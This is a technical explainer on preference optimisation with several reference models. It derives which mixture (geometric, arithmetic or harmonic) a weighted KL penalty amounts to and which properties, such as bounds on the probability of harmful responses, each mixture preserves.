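# Combining several reference policies in preference optimisation: which properties a mixture keeps and which it can lose

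## What is a reference policy, and why use more than one?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label which response people (or a model standing in for them) prefer, and train the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from a fixed model, called the reference policy, or reference for short. Usually there is only one reference, a copy of the model from before preference training. More recently, researchers have tried several references at once, such as models from different developers, hoping that the trained model will take on good qualities from each.

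### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. If a model gives the first token 0.5, the second 0.9 and the end-of-text token 0.8, that short response has probability 0.36. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) and most of this literature use "policy" to mean the resulting rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. These probabilities sum to 1, so making one response more likely means making others less likely.

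A reward is a number that scores a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of preference optimisation, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train the policy to earn high scores from it. They usually relate scores to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if r₁ is one point higher.

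*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that when a model is trained for reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. A perfect reward would not help, the paper adds, because nobody wants a model that can produce only one text. Real reward models are also accurate only near the kind of text they learned from, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives as a main reason for keeping the policy close to where it started. Otherwise, the model learns too much from one reward and gets worse at everything else, which Lambert calls over-optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

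The standard remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

maximise (expected reward of π) − β · KL(π || ref)

Here π is the policy in training and ref is the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose formula is given below, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty strength β sets how much extra reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure from the reference.

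This objective has an exact solution. For each response y to a given prompt,

π(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. If one writes out the penalty and collects terms, the whole objective turns into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to the policy in the formula. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

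Suppose the reference gives a dull answer probability 0.8 and a good answer 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The solution gives the good answer a probability of about 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1, so when the penalty is weak, even a modest difference in reward can outweigh the reference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two responses with equal reward keep exactly the ratio they had under the reference, whatever β is. A response with probability zero under the reference stays at zero. These results describe the ideal end point, which a real training run only approaches, but they explain why the choice of reference matters. Where the reward doesn't influence a trained model's behaviour, much of that behaviour comes from the reference.

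### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same responses, KL(p || q) is the sum over all responses of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. The objective above uses reverse KL, KL(π || ref), which puts the trained policy first. Forward KL, KL(ref || π), puts the reference first.

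This example uses a prompt with only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer. The table gives both divergences, computed with natural logarithms, for four combinations of reference and trained policy.

| Reference (refusal / answer) | Trained policy (refusal / answer) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
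| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |

In the upper two rows, the policy has dropped a response that the reference gives half of the time. The reverse KL penalty for this is small because, as *TMPO* (2026) explains term by term, a response that the policy never produces adds nothing to the reverse sum, however common it is under the reference. The forward KL penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving that response approaches zero. In the lower two rows, the policy gives a response that the reference rarely or never gives, and the reverse penalty is the one that can grow without limit. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) similarly describes forward KL as penalising too little probability where the reference has some, and reverse KL as discouraging responses that are unlikely under the reference. If the "answer" in the last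 row is a set of harmful instructions, a reverse KL penalty excludes it completely, while a forward KL penalty only discourages it somewhat.

When the training objective includes a reward, either direction of KL can produce a narrow or a broad policy. The spread depends mainly on β and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against applying the usual textbook labels to preference training. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on a few likely responses, and forward KL "mass covering", meaning that it spreads over all of them. These labels fit cases where the trained distribution is too simple to match its target.

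The two penalties do lead to different solutions, though. With forward KL the best policy is

π(y) = β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example of the dull and the good answer, this gives the good answer 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. The dull answer, nearly extinct under reverse KL at that second setting, keeps about 8%.

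### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) to reach the reverse KL solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Take logarithms in the solution and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the reward of the preferred response, y⁺, and that of the rejected one, y⁻. Both respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the margin m = β log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)).
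3. Choose the policy under which the recorded preferences are most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs in the data.

The cancellation in the second step makes the method practical, because Z is a sum over every possible response and takes a lot of computation even to estimate. At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and each pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin rises to 0.14, the predicted chance that a person prefers y⁺ rises from 50% to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63.

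DPO remains in wide use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes applying it to a small language model for writing, instruction following and safety, with β = 0.1 and more than 100,000 preference pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) notes that the reference is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned to imitate good example responses but has not yet seen any comparisons. Some current methods do without a reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses objectives such as SimPO, which compare the two responses under the trained policy alone, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) sets β to zero when training its teacher models by reinforcement learning.

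A reference policy affects the DPO loss only through the probabilities it assigns to y⁺ and y⁻ in each pair. The formula doesn't require these probabilities to come from the model that training started from, or from a single model.

### Several references

Le, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, extended DPO to this case. They start from an objective in which a weighted sum of divergences replaces the single penalty:

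maximise (expected reward of π) − β · [w₁ · KL(π || ref₁) + … + w_K · KL(π || ref_K)]

The mixing weights w₁ to w_K sum to 1 and set each of the K references' share of the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) covers both this objective and its forward KL counterpart, where each reference is the first argument of its divergence. Training still starts from a single policy, for which Le and colleagues use one of the references. The other references affect training only through the penalty.

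If the references differ, no policy can bring this sum to zero. Suppose reference A refuses with probability 0.99 and reference B answers with probability 0.99, with equal mixing weights and reverse KL. A policy identical to A has a divergence of 0 from A and 4.50 from B, for an average of 2.25. A policy that refuses half the time has a divergence of 1.61 from each, so its average is 1.61. The penalty is therefore lower for a compromise, and its exact form determines whether that compromise is an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic average of the references.

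The same mathematics applies to distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of one or more teachers. Di and colleagues treat a reference policy as another teacher, so results about students with several teachers often carry over to policies with several references.

Le and colleagues give two reasons for using several references. Models are good at different inputs, so a combination might do well on a wider range of tasks than any one model. Several constraints together might also regularise training more strongly, reducing overfitting and reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* argues that a single reference offers a narrow range of knowledge and phrasing, pulls training towards its own quirks and deficiencies, and leaves the many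 other available models unused. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, add that a small model could learn complementary strengths from several larger ones, though in their own experiments a single reference usually did better.

These are reasons to try the method, but the objective does not guarantee any of them. With fixed mixing weights, a reference that is poor at mathematics gets the same weight on a mathematics question as one that is good at it. Le and colleagues also propose a rule that resets the weights for each pair according to how sharply each reference separates the two responses, but a reference can separate them sharply and still favour the wrong one. Adding references does not necessarily strengthen regularisation either. The mixing weights sum to 1, so adding references does not raise β,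 and any extra protection has to come from where the combined anchor lies.

Developers want to combine models with different strengths. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps, often with tools) and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilling both into a single student. For each response, the student learned from one expert, chosen by the type of task, rather than from an average of the two. A penalty with several references instead holds the policy near all of them on every prompt. If reference A is safe and reference B is helpful, or if both are safe, which of these properties will a policy held near both have?

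## Which single policy do several references amount to?

A weighted sum of KL penalties towards several references has the same effect on the trained policy as one KL penalty towards a mixture of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this mixture is geometric under reverse KL and arithmetic under forward KL. Le and colleagues instead maximised an approximation to the reverse KL objective, which leads to a harmonic mixture.

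Suppose a user asks how vaccines work and only three responses are possible: a technical explanation, a short summary and a story. The table gives the probability of each response under two references and under the three mixtures, which weight the references equally.

| Policy | Technical explanation | Short summary | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reference B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
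| Arithmetic mixture | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Harmonic mixture | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Neither reference ranks the summary first, yet it is the most likely response under the harmonic mixture.

### Reverse KL and the geometric mixture

The weighted sum of reverse KL penalties reduces to a single divergence in three steps.

1. Each divergence is a sum over responses, so the K sums merge into one. The term for response y is π(y) times the weighted average of log(π(y)/ref₁(y)), …, log(π(y)/ref_K(y)).
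2. The mixing weights sum to 1, so the parts containing log π(y) add up to exactly log π(y). The rest is the weighted average of the references' log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of g(y) = ref₁(y)^w₁ · … · ref_K(y)^w_K. The penalty is now the sum over all responses of π(y) · log(π(y)/g(y)).
3. The values g(y) usually sum to less than 1, so they do not form a policy. Call their sum F, the agreement between the references. Dividing by F gives the geometric mixture G(y) = g(y)/F and leaves a constant behind:

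w₁ · KL(π || ref₁) + … + w_K · KL(π || ref_K) = KL(π || G) − log F

In the example, g is √(0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.265 for both the technical explanation and the story, and 0.2 for the summary. The three values add up to F = 0.729, and dividing each by F gives the probabilities in the table.

F cannot exceed 1, because a geometric average is never larger than the arithmetic average of the same numbers, and the arithmetic averages sum to 1. It equals 1 only when the references are identical. The constant −log F, which is 0.316 here, is therefore the part of the penalty that every policy incurs. For the earlier pair of a refusing and an answering reference, F is 0.20 and −log F is 1.61, so the even compromise was already the best one.

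Since F does not depend on π, it has no influence on which policy is best. Adding the reward gives the one-reference problem again, with G as the reference:

π(y) = G(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the DPO margin, log F cancels along with log Z, leaving the weighted average of the margins that the references would give separately. From each reference, a developer needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair.

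The identity behind this is older than preference optimisation. Statisticians call the geometric mixture a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to combine experts' forecasts. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, a 2009 paper in decision analysis, derived the arithmetic and geometric mixtures from the two directions of KL divergence, and *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) covers the geometric result in a survey of pooling methods. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* added the reward to the problem.

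*Information from coincidences* (2026) describes logarithmic pools as the only pools for which combining and Bayesian updating can happen in either order. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reward as evidence, so applying it to a reference is a Bayesian update. One can therefore mix the references and then apply the reward, or solve the problem separately for each reference and take the geometric mixture of the solutions, and get the same policy. Suppose the technical explanation has reward 1, the other responses have reward 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives the technical explanation 0.86 with reference A alone and 0.23 with reference B alone. The geometric mixture of those two policies gives it 0.61, the same as the formula gives with G as the reference.

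*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also gives the highest value that the objective can reach, reward minus penalty:

β · log of the sum over all y of g(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With the same reward, the value with both references is 0.17. It would be 0.79 with reference A alone and 0.16 with reference B alone, for an average of 0.47. The paper proves that the value with several references never exceeds the weighted average of the values with each alone. It then proposes choosing the mixing weights for each prompt to maximise the value. But the inequality implies that no mixture can have a higher value than the best single reference, so this rule would move all the weight to one reference, here A. A's higher value partly reflects the smaller penalty when the policy no longer has to stay near B, so it does not make A the better choice.

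### Forward KL and the arithmetic mixture

With forward KL the policy appears only inside the logarithm, so the penalty splits into two parts. The first contains only the references: it is the weighted sum of ref_i(y) · log ref_i(y) over all references and responses. The second is minus the sum over responses of M(y) · log π(y), where

M(y) = w₁ · ref₁(y) + … + w_K · ref_K(y)

is the arithmetic mixture. Adding and subtracting the sum of M(y) · log M(y) turns the second part into a divergence:

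w₁ · KL(ref₁ || π) + … + w_K · KL(ref_K || π) = KL(M || π) + constant

The constant is the entropy of M minus the weighted average of the references' entropies. Entropy, the sum of −p(y) · log p(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, M has entropy 1.055 and each reference has 0.802, so the unavoidable penalty is 0.253.

As before, the constant does not affect the choice of policy. The best policy has the forward KL form already given for one reference, with M in its place:

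π(y) = β · M(y) / (Λ − r(y))

This solution is implicit because Λ generally has no simple formula. Λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β, and raising it lowers every probability, so a numerical search can find it when there are few responses. With reward 1 for the technical explanation and β = 1, Λ is 1.63 and the three responses have probabilities 0.63, 0.12 and 0.25.

Λ also cancels when we compare two responses, so forward KL has its own DPO loss. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = Λ − β · M(y)/π(y), and the margin becomes β · M(y⁻)/π(y⁻) − β · M(y⁺)/π(y⁺). This margin uses probability ratios where ordinary DPO uses their logarithms, and the ratios can become very large on long responses. Suppose the policy starts equal to the mixture, β is 0.1, and training then halves the probability of the rejected response ten times. This change increases the ordinary margin by 0.69 and the forward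 KL margin by 102.

Di and colleagues derive the same two mixtures for distillation, where each corresponds to a way of collecting data. The student approaches the arithmetic mixture if a randomly chosen teacher writes each response and the student learns to predict the text. It approaches the geometric mixture if it writes the responses itself and learns from the log-probabilities the teachers assign to them. The mixing weights can differ from prompt to prompt, and a teacher that covers a given prompt more often gets a larger weight there.

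Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, likens combining distributions with reverse KL roughly to "and", and with forward KL to "or". A response needs support from every reference to do well in the geometric mixture, while strong support from one can be enough in the arithmetic mixture. Papers differ in which direction they call forward, so comparing them requires checking the formulas. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves the same pair of results but calls the divergence from the combined distribution to its members "forward" KL.

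*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds how much a policy loses when the reward is learned from n comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss in the penalised objective shrinks like 1/n for reverse KL and 1/√n for forward KL, and the loss in reward alone shrinks like 1/√n for both. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) obtained the same 1/n rate for a single reference in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*.

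### A lower bound and the harmonic mixture

Le and colleagues started from the reverse KL objective. They thought an exact solution was hard to derive because the KL terms are nonlinear, so they replaced the penalty with a larger one for which they could solve the problem. But the nonlinear part, π(y) · log π(y), causes no difficulty because it is the same in every term, as the derivation of the geometric mixture shows.

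Their replacement uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. For each response,

w₁ · log(π(y)/ref₁(y)) + … + w_K · log(π(y)/ref_K(y)) ≤ log[w₁ · π(y)/ref₁(y) + … + w_K · π(y)/ref_K(y)]

On the right, π(y) is a common factor. Taking it out leaves log(π(y)/h(y)), where

h(y) = 1 / [w₁/ref₁(y) + … + w_K/ref_K(y)]

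is the weighted harmonic average of the references' probabilities. Since the new penalty is at least as large as the true one, the new objective is a lower bound on the true objective. The policy that maximises this bound is h(y) · exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Le and colleagues note that h itself need not be a probability distribution. In the example h is 0.175, 0.2 and 0.175, which sums to 0.55, and rescaling gives the harmonic mixture in the table.

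The bound inflates the penalty only for responses on which the references disagree. Both references give the summary 0.2, so the two sides of the inequality are equal for it. For the technical explanation and the story, the right side is larger by log(0.265/0.175), or 0.41. The policy that maximises the bound therefore moves towards the summary.

The next table gives the penalty for four candidate policies in the example, under each of the three formulas.

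| Policy | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty | Penalty in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.914 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.331 | **0.253** | 0.661 |
| Geometric mixture | **0.316** | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Harmonic mixture | 0.335 | 0.317 | **0.598** |

Each mixture has the lowest penalty, shown in bold, under its own formula. Under the true reverse KL penalty, which Le and colleagues set out to use, the harmonic mixture has a slightly higher penalty than even the arithmetic one. The differences are small in this example, and all three mixtures are much closer to the pair of references than A is. Still, the harmonic mixture has a different most probable response from the exact solution.

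The harmonic mixture is the exact solution to another problem, which leaves out the reward and replaces each reverse KL term with the chi-squared divergence from π to that reference. This divergence is the sum of π(y)²/ref(y), minus 1, so the penalty becomes the sum of π(y)²/h(y), minus 1. Because π(y) is squared, the penalty is very large when π gives a response much more probability than any one reference does.

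Le and colleagues' method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), replaces the single reference in the DPO loss with the harmonic reference h. Wu and Echarghaoui also use h for the MRPO versions of their weighting methods, so the results for those versions are not a test of the exact reverse KL solution.

Le and colleagues also defend their choice against a simpler method, Multi-DPO, which computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and averages the losses. In both methods, the size of an update depends on how strongly the policy's implied rewards favour the rejected response. Le and colleagues state that when these rewards favour the rejected response relative to every reference, MRPO's update is at least as large as Multi-DPO's, so it corrects the error at least as fast.

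This isn't true in general. One counterexample has β = 1, equal mixing weights and a policy that gives both responses in a pair probability 0.1. Both references give the rejected response 0.1, and they give the preferred one 0.2 and 0.4. Relative to either reference, the policy's implied rewards favour the rejected response. The factor that scales the update is 0.733 for Multi-DPO and 0.727 for MRPO. MRPO's factor is only slightly smaller, but this contradicts the claim even though the references are fairly similar. Evidence that MRPO is better than Multi-DPO therefore has to come from experiments.

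### Why lower averages favour the compromise

The three averages belong to one family. To compute a member of it, we raise each reference's probability for a response to some power p, take the weighted average, take the p-th root, and rescale so that the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. With p = 1 this gives the arithmetic mixture, as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mixture, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mixture. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) calls the family Hölder pooling and uses it to move between the arithmetic and geometric mixtures.

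Lowering p gives the smallest probability more influence on the average. The references agree on the summary, so its average is 0.2 whatever p is. For the technical explanation, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.265 and then to 0.175. The summary's probability after rescaling rises only because the averages for the other responses fall. As p goes to negative infinity, each average approaches the smaller of the two probabilities, and the summary's share approaches half of the total.

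*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) observes that geometric mixtures tend to be more concentrated than arithmetic ones, and often closer to having a single peak. The second tendency is visible here. The arithmetic mixture keeps a peak at each reference's favourite response, with a dip between them. The geometric mixture makes the dip shallower, and the harmonic mixture turns it into a peak. Moving towards a response that both references make reasonably likely makes sense if one of the favourites is a serious mistake that the other reference makes unlikely. But if both favourites are good and the summary between them is merely bland, the harmonic mixture makes the bland summary the most likely response.

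The effect is far stronger with real text, because small differences per token multiply over a response. Suppose two references differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token. Over 300 tokens their log-probabilities differ by 30, so their probabilities differ by a factor of about ten trillion. With equal mixing weights, the harmonic average is then almost exactly twice the smaller probability, and the other reference hardly matters. Raising the less favourable reference's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the logarithm of the harmonic average by only 0.6, but lowers that of the geometric average by 12. A developer who tunes the mixing weights therefore has much more control over the geometric mixture's probability for such a response.

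Le and colleagues limit these gaps by clipping the other references' log-probabilities to within a set percentage of those of the first reference, from which training starts. If the first reference gives a response a log-probability of −300 and the limit is 5%, the others can contribute only values between −315 and −285. Clipping makes training more stable, but the method then mixes the first reference with altered versions of the others.

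Mixing weights also need care when some references are closely related. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that splitting a member into identical copies changes neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mixture if the copies share its original weight. The same is true of the harmonic mixture. Equal weighting breaks this condition. If a developer adds a second copy of reference A to the example and gives each of the three references a weight of one third, the geometric mixture's probability for the technical explanation rises from 0.36 to 0.48, though the copy adds no information. Models from the same family can have a similar effect, even though they are not exact copies. Three of the seven references in Wu and Echarghaoui's experiments are Qwen models, so equal weights would give that family three sevenths of the total.

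## What does it mean for a mixture to keep a property?

The three mixtures differ in which characteristics of their reference models they keep. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes a model trained with several references as one that "reflects the characteristics of all reference models", but this is true of only some characteristics. To determine which ones each mixture keeps, we need to define a property and what it means to keep one.

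### Properties as sets of policies

For a given prompt, we can treat a property as the set of policies that have it. For example, "refuses at least 99% of the time" is the set of policies that give refusals a total probability of at least 0.99, and "prefers the summary to the story" is the set of policies that make the summary more likely than the story.

A mixture inherits a property if it has the property whenever all of its references do, whatever the mixing weights. In mathematical terms, the set of policies with that property is closed under mixing. Otherwise, some combinations of references lose the property, though others may keep it.

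The arithmetic mixture keeps a property exactly when the policies that have it form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) extends this idea to other averages. It calls a set α-convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, where the number α fixes the kind of mixture. Ordinary convexity is the case α = 1. For the three mixtures here, checking pairs is enough, because any mixture of many references can be built by adding one reference at a time with suitable weights.

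Some properties concern an average over many prompts, and a mixture is guaranteed to keep these only if its weights are the same for every prompt. Suppose reference A gives harmful responses to prompt 1 with probability 0 and to prompt 2 with probability 0.02, while B does the reverse. Each has an average risk of 0.01. A rule that gives all the weight to B on prompt 1 and to A on prompt 2 has a risk of 0.02 on both prompts, which doubles the average.

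### What all, most or one of the references have

Inheritance concerns only properties that every reference has. One could also require a mixture to keep any property that most of its references have, or even any property that just one has. A developer who combines a safe reference with a helpful one to get a model that is both needs the last and strongest requirement, because each reference may lack the other's property.

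No method can keep every property of every reference policy. If A refuses with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, then A refuses more than half the time and B refuses less than half the time, and no policy can have both properties.

Majorities can contradict each other too, as in this example with three references and three responses.

| Response | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
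|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Two of the three references make response 1 more likely than response 2, two make 2 more likely than 3, and two make 3 more likely than 1. No policy can agree with all three majorities. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. With equal mixing weights, each of the three mixtures gives every response a probability of one third and so agrees with none of the majorities. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* connects averaging probabilities to such voting problems. It shows that the same kinds of axioms lead to arithmetic averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgements, meaning that the result always copies one member.

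A safe majority of references can be enough to preserve one kind of property, such as a low probability of harm, if the mixture uses a median instead of an average. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) study how to combine models when some may be unsafe or even malicious. They point out that one unsafe model can spoil an arithmetic mixture, and consider assigning each response the median of its probabilities under the references, then rescaling. Suppose that A assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39 to two harmless responses and 0.01 to a harmful one, that B assigns them 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, and that C always produces the harmful one. With equal weights, the arithmetic mixture assigns the harmful response a probability of 0.34. The geometric and harmonic mixtures always produce it, because C assigns zero probability to both harmless responses. The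 medians are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.01, so after rescaling the harmful response has probability 0.01/0.80, or 0.0125.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general bound for the median. If a majority of the references are safe, the median mixture's probability for any unsafe set is at most the sum of the safe references' probabilities for that set, divided by the overlap of the safe references. This holds because the median for each response lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe majority gives it. So before rescaling, the unsafe set's total is at most that sum, and the total over all responses is at least the overlap. In the example, the bound is 0.02/0.80 = 0.025. The bound becomes useless when the overlap is tiny, which Kalai and colleagues warn can happen even with harmless language models. They also know of no efficient way to sample from the median.

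### Average scores and the probability of a set

Let s(y) be any score for a response, such as its length in words. The average score under the arithmetic mixture is

w₁ · (average of s under ref₁) + … + w_K · (average of s under ref_K)

because M(y) is a weighted sum and one can add up the terms for each reference separately. The result lies between the lowest and highest of the references' averages, so any limit they share survives. If s is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others, its average is the probability of a harmful response. Two references that each give harmful responses at most 1% of the time therefore have an arithmetic mixture that does so at most 1% of the time. Nobody needs a list of the harmful responses for this to hold.

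If the number of possible responses is finite, the converse also holds: the closed properties that the arithmetic mixture inherits are exactly those that can be written as a list, possibly infinite, of bounds on average scores. This is because a closed convex set (one that includes its boundary) is the set of all points that satisfy some list of linear inequalities, and a linear inequality on a policy is a bound on an average score. For example, "gives the technical explanation a probability of at least 0.9" is such a bound, so the mixture inherits it. The mixture can lose "gives some response a probability of at least 0.9", because if A gives 0.9 to the explanation and B gives 0.9 to the story, an equal mixture may give neither much more than 0.45.

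Any rule that keeps every bound the references share on every average score must return an arithmetic mixture of them. If the result were not such a mixture, a plane would separate it from the set of arithmetic mixtures. The score corresponding to that plane would then have a higher average under the result than under any reference, breaking a shared bound. The mixing weights may still depend on the references or the prompt.

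The geometric and harmonic mixtures must therefore break some of these limits. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. The geometric averages are 0.236 for each kind of rain and 0.5 for no rain. These sum to 0.971, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises no rain to 0.515, above the 1/2 that both forecasters gave it. The harmonic mixture raises it to 0.529.

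Two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan, agree that the total probability of rain is 0.5 but disagree about its kind. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 0.49 and light rain 0.01, and Stefan gives the reverse. Their disagreement lowers the geometric and harmonic averages for both kinds of rain, so rescaling the averages to sum to one raises the probability of no rain from 0.5 to 0.78 under the geometric mixture and 0.93 under the harmonic one. In a language model, the kinds of rain correspond to different wordings of the same answer, and the same shift can raise the total probability of harmful responses above its level in every reference.

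All three mixtures do keep one kind of bound, a minimum probability for a single response. An average is never below the smallest number in it. The geometric and harmonic averages sum to at most 1 over all responses, so rescaling them to sum to 1 never lowers them. If both references give the exact response "408" to a multiplication question with probability at least 0.9, every mixture does too. This guarantee does not extend to a correct answer that the references word differently.

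### Impossible responses

A policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. With positive mixing weights, the arithmetic mixture's support is the union of the references' supports, because a weighted sum of probabilities is zero only if every term is zero. The geometric mixture's support is their intersection, because one zero factor makes the product zero. The harmonic mixture's support is also their intersection, because as one reference's probability approaches zero, its inverse grows without limit and the harmonic mean falls to zero.

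A response that is impossible under every reference is therefore impossible under all three mixtures. The same holds for a set of responses, because a set has probability zero only if each response in it does. Zero is also the only upper limit on a set's probability that the geometric and harmonic mixtures always keep.

When only some references exclude a response, the arithmetic mixture still allows it, while the other two mixtures exclude it. The arithmetic mixture therefore allows the union of what the references allow, and the other two allow only the intersection. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* lists as a disadvantage of the arithmetic mixture that no single member can veto an outcome. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains a student model towards a geometric mixture of its own predictions and a teacher's, partly to get such a veto. The better behaviour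 depends on the response, since a developer needs the intersection to exclude a dangerous recipe but the union to preserve a rare skill.

If every response has zero probability under at least one reference, F is zero and the geometric mixture does not exist. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this case by defining geometric pooling only for people who give every outcome a positive probability.

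Language models normally give every response at least a tiny probability, so in practice exclusion is a matter of degree. Suppose A gives a response probability 10⁻¹² and B gives it probability 0.5. The table shows the averages before rescaling.

| Mixing weight of A | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0000007 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.034 | 10⁻¹¹ |

At a mixing weight of 0.1, A does little to lower the response's probability in the geometric mixture, even though A alone makes the response practically impossible. Rescaling the averages to sum to 1 can weaken A's effect further, because it divides each average by the same total, which may be small.

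### Relative odds of two responses

The odds of response y₁ against response y₂ are the ratio of their probabilities. In all three mixtures, these odds stay between the lowest and highest odds among the references. Suppose every reference makes y₁ at least c times as likely as y₂. Raising the inputs never lowers any of the three averages, and multiplying all the inputs by c multiplies the average by c. So the average for y₁ is at least c times the average for y₂. Rescaling divides both averages by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The same argument gives the upper limit.

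With c = 1, this means that the mixture keeps any ranking that all the references share. If they all have the same most likely response, that response is also the most likely in the mixture, which follows from comparing it with each other response in turn.

Where the odds fall within the range depends on the mixture. Suppose A gives two responses probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, for odds of 4, and B gives them 0.01 and 0.04, for odds of 0.25. With equal weights, the mixed odds are 2.9 under the arithmetic mixture, 1 under the geometric one and 0.34 under the harmonic one. The arithmetic result is closer to A's odds because A gives these responses more probability, and the harmonic result is closer to B's because B gives them less. The geometric mixture takes the geometric mean of the odds, so the total probability each reference gives the pair does not affect the result.

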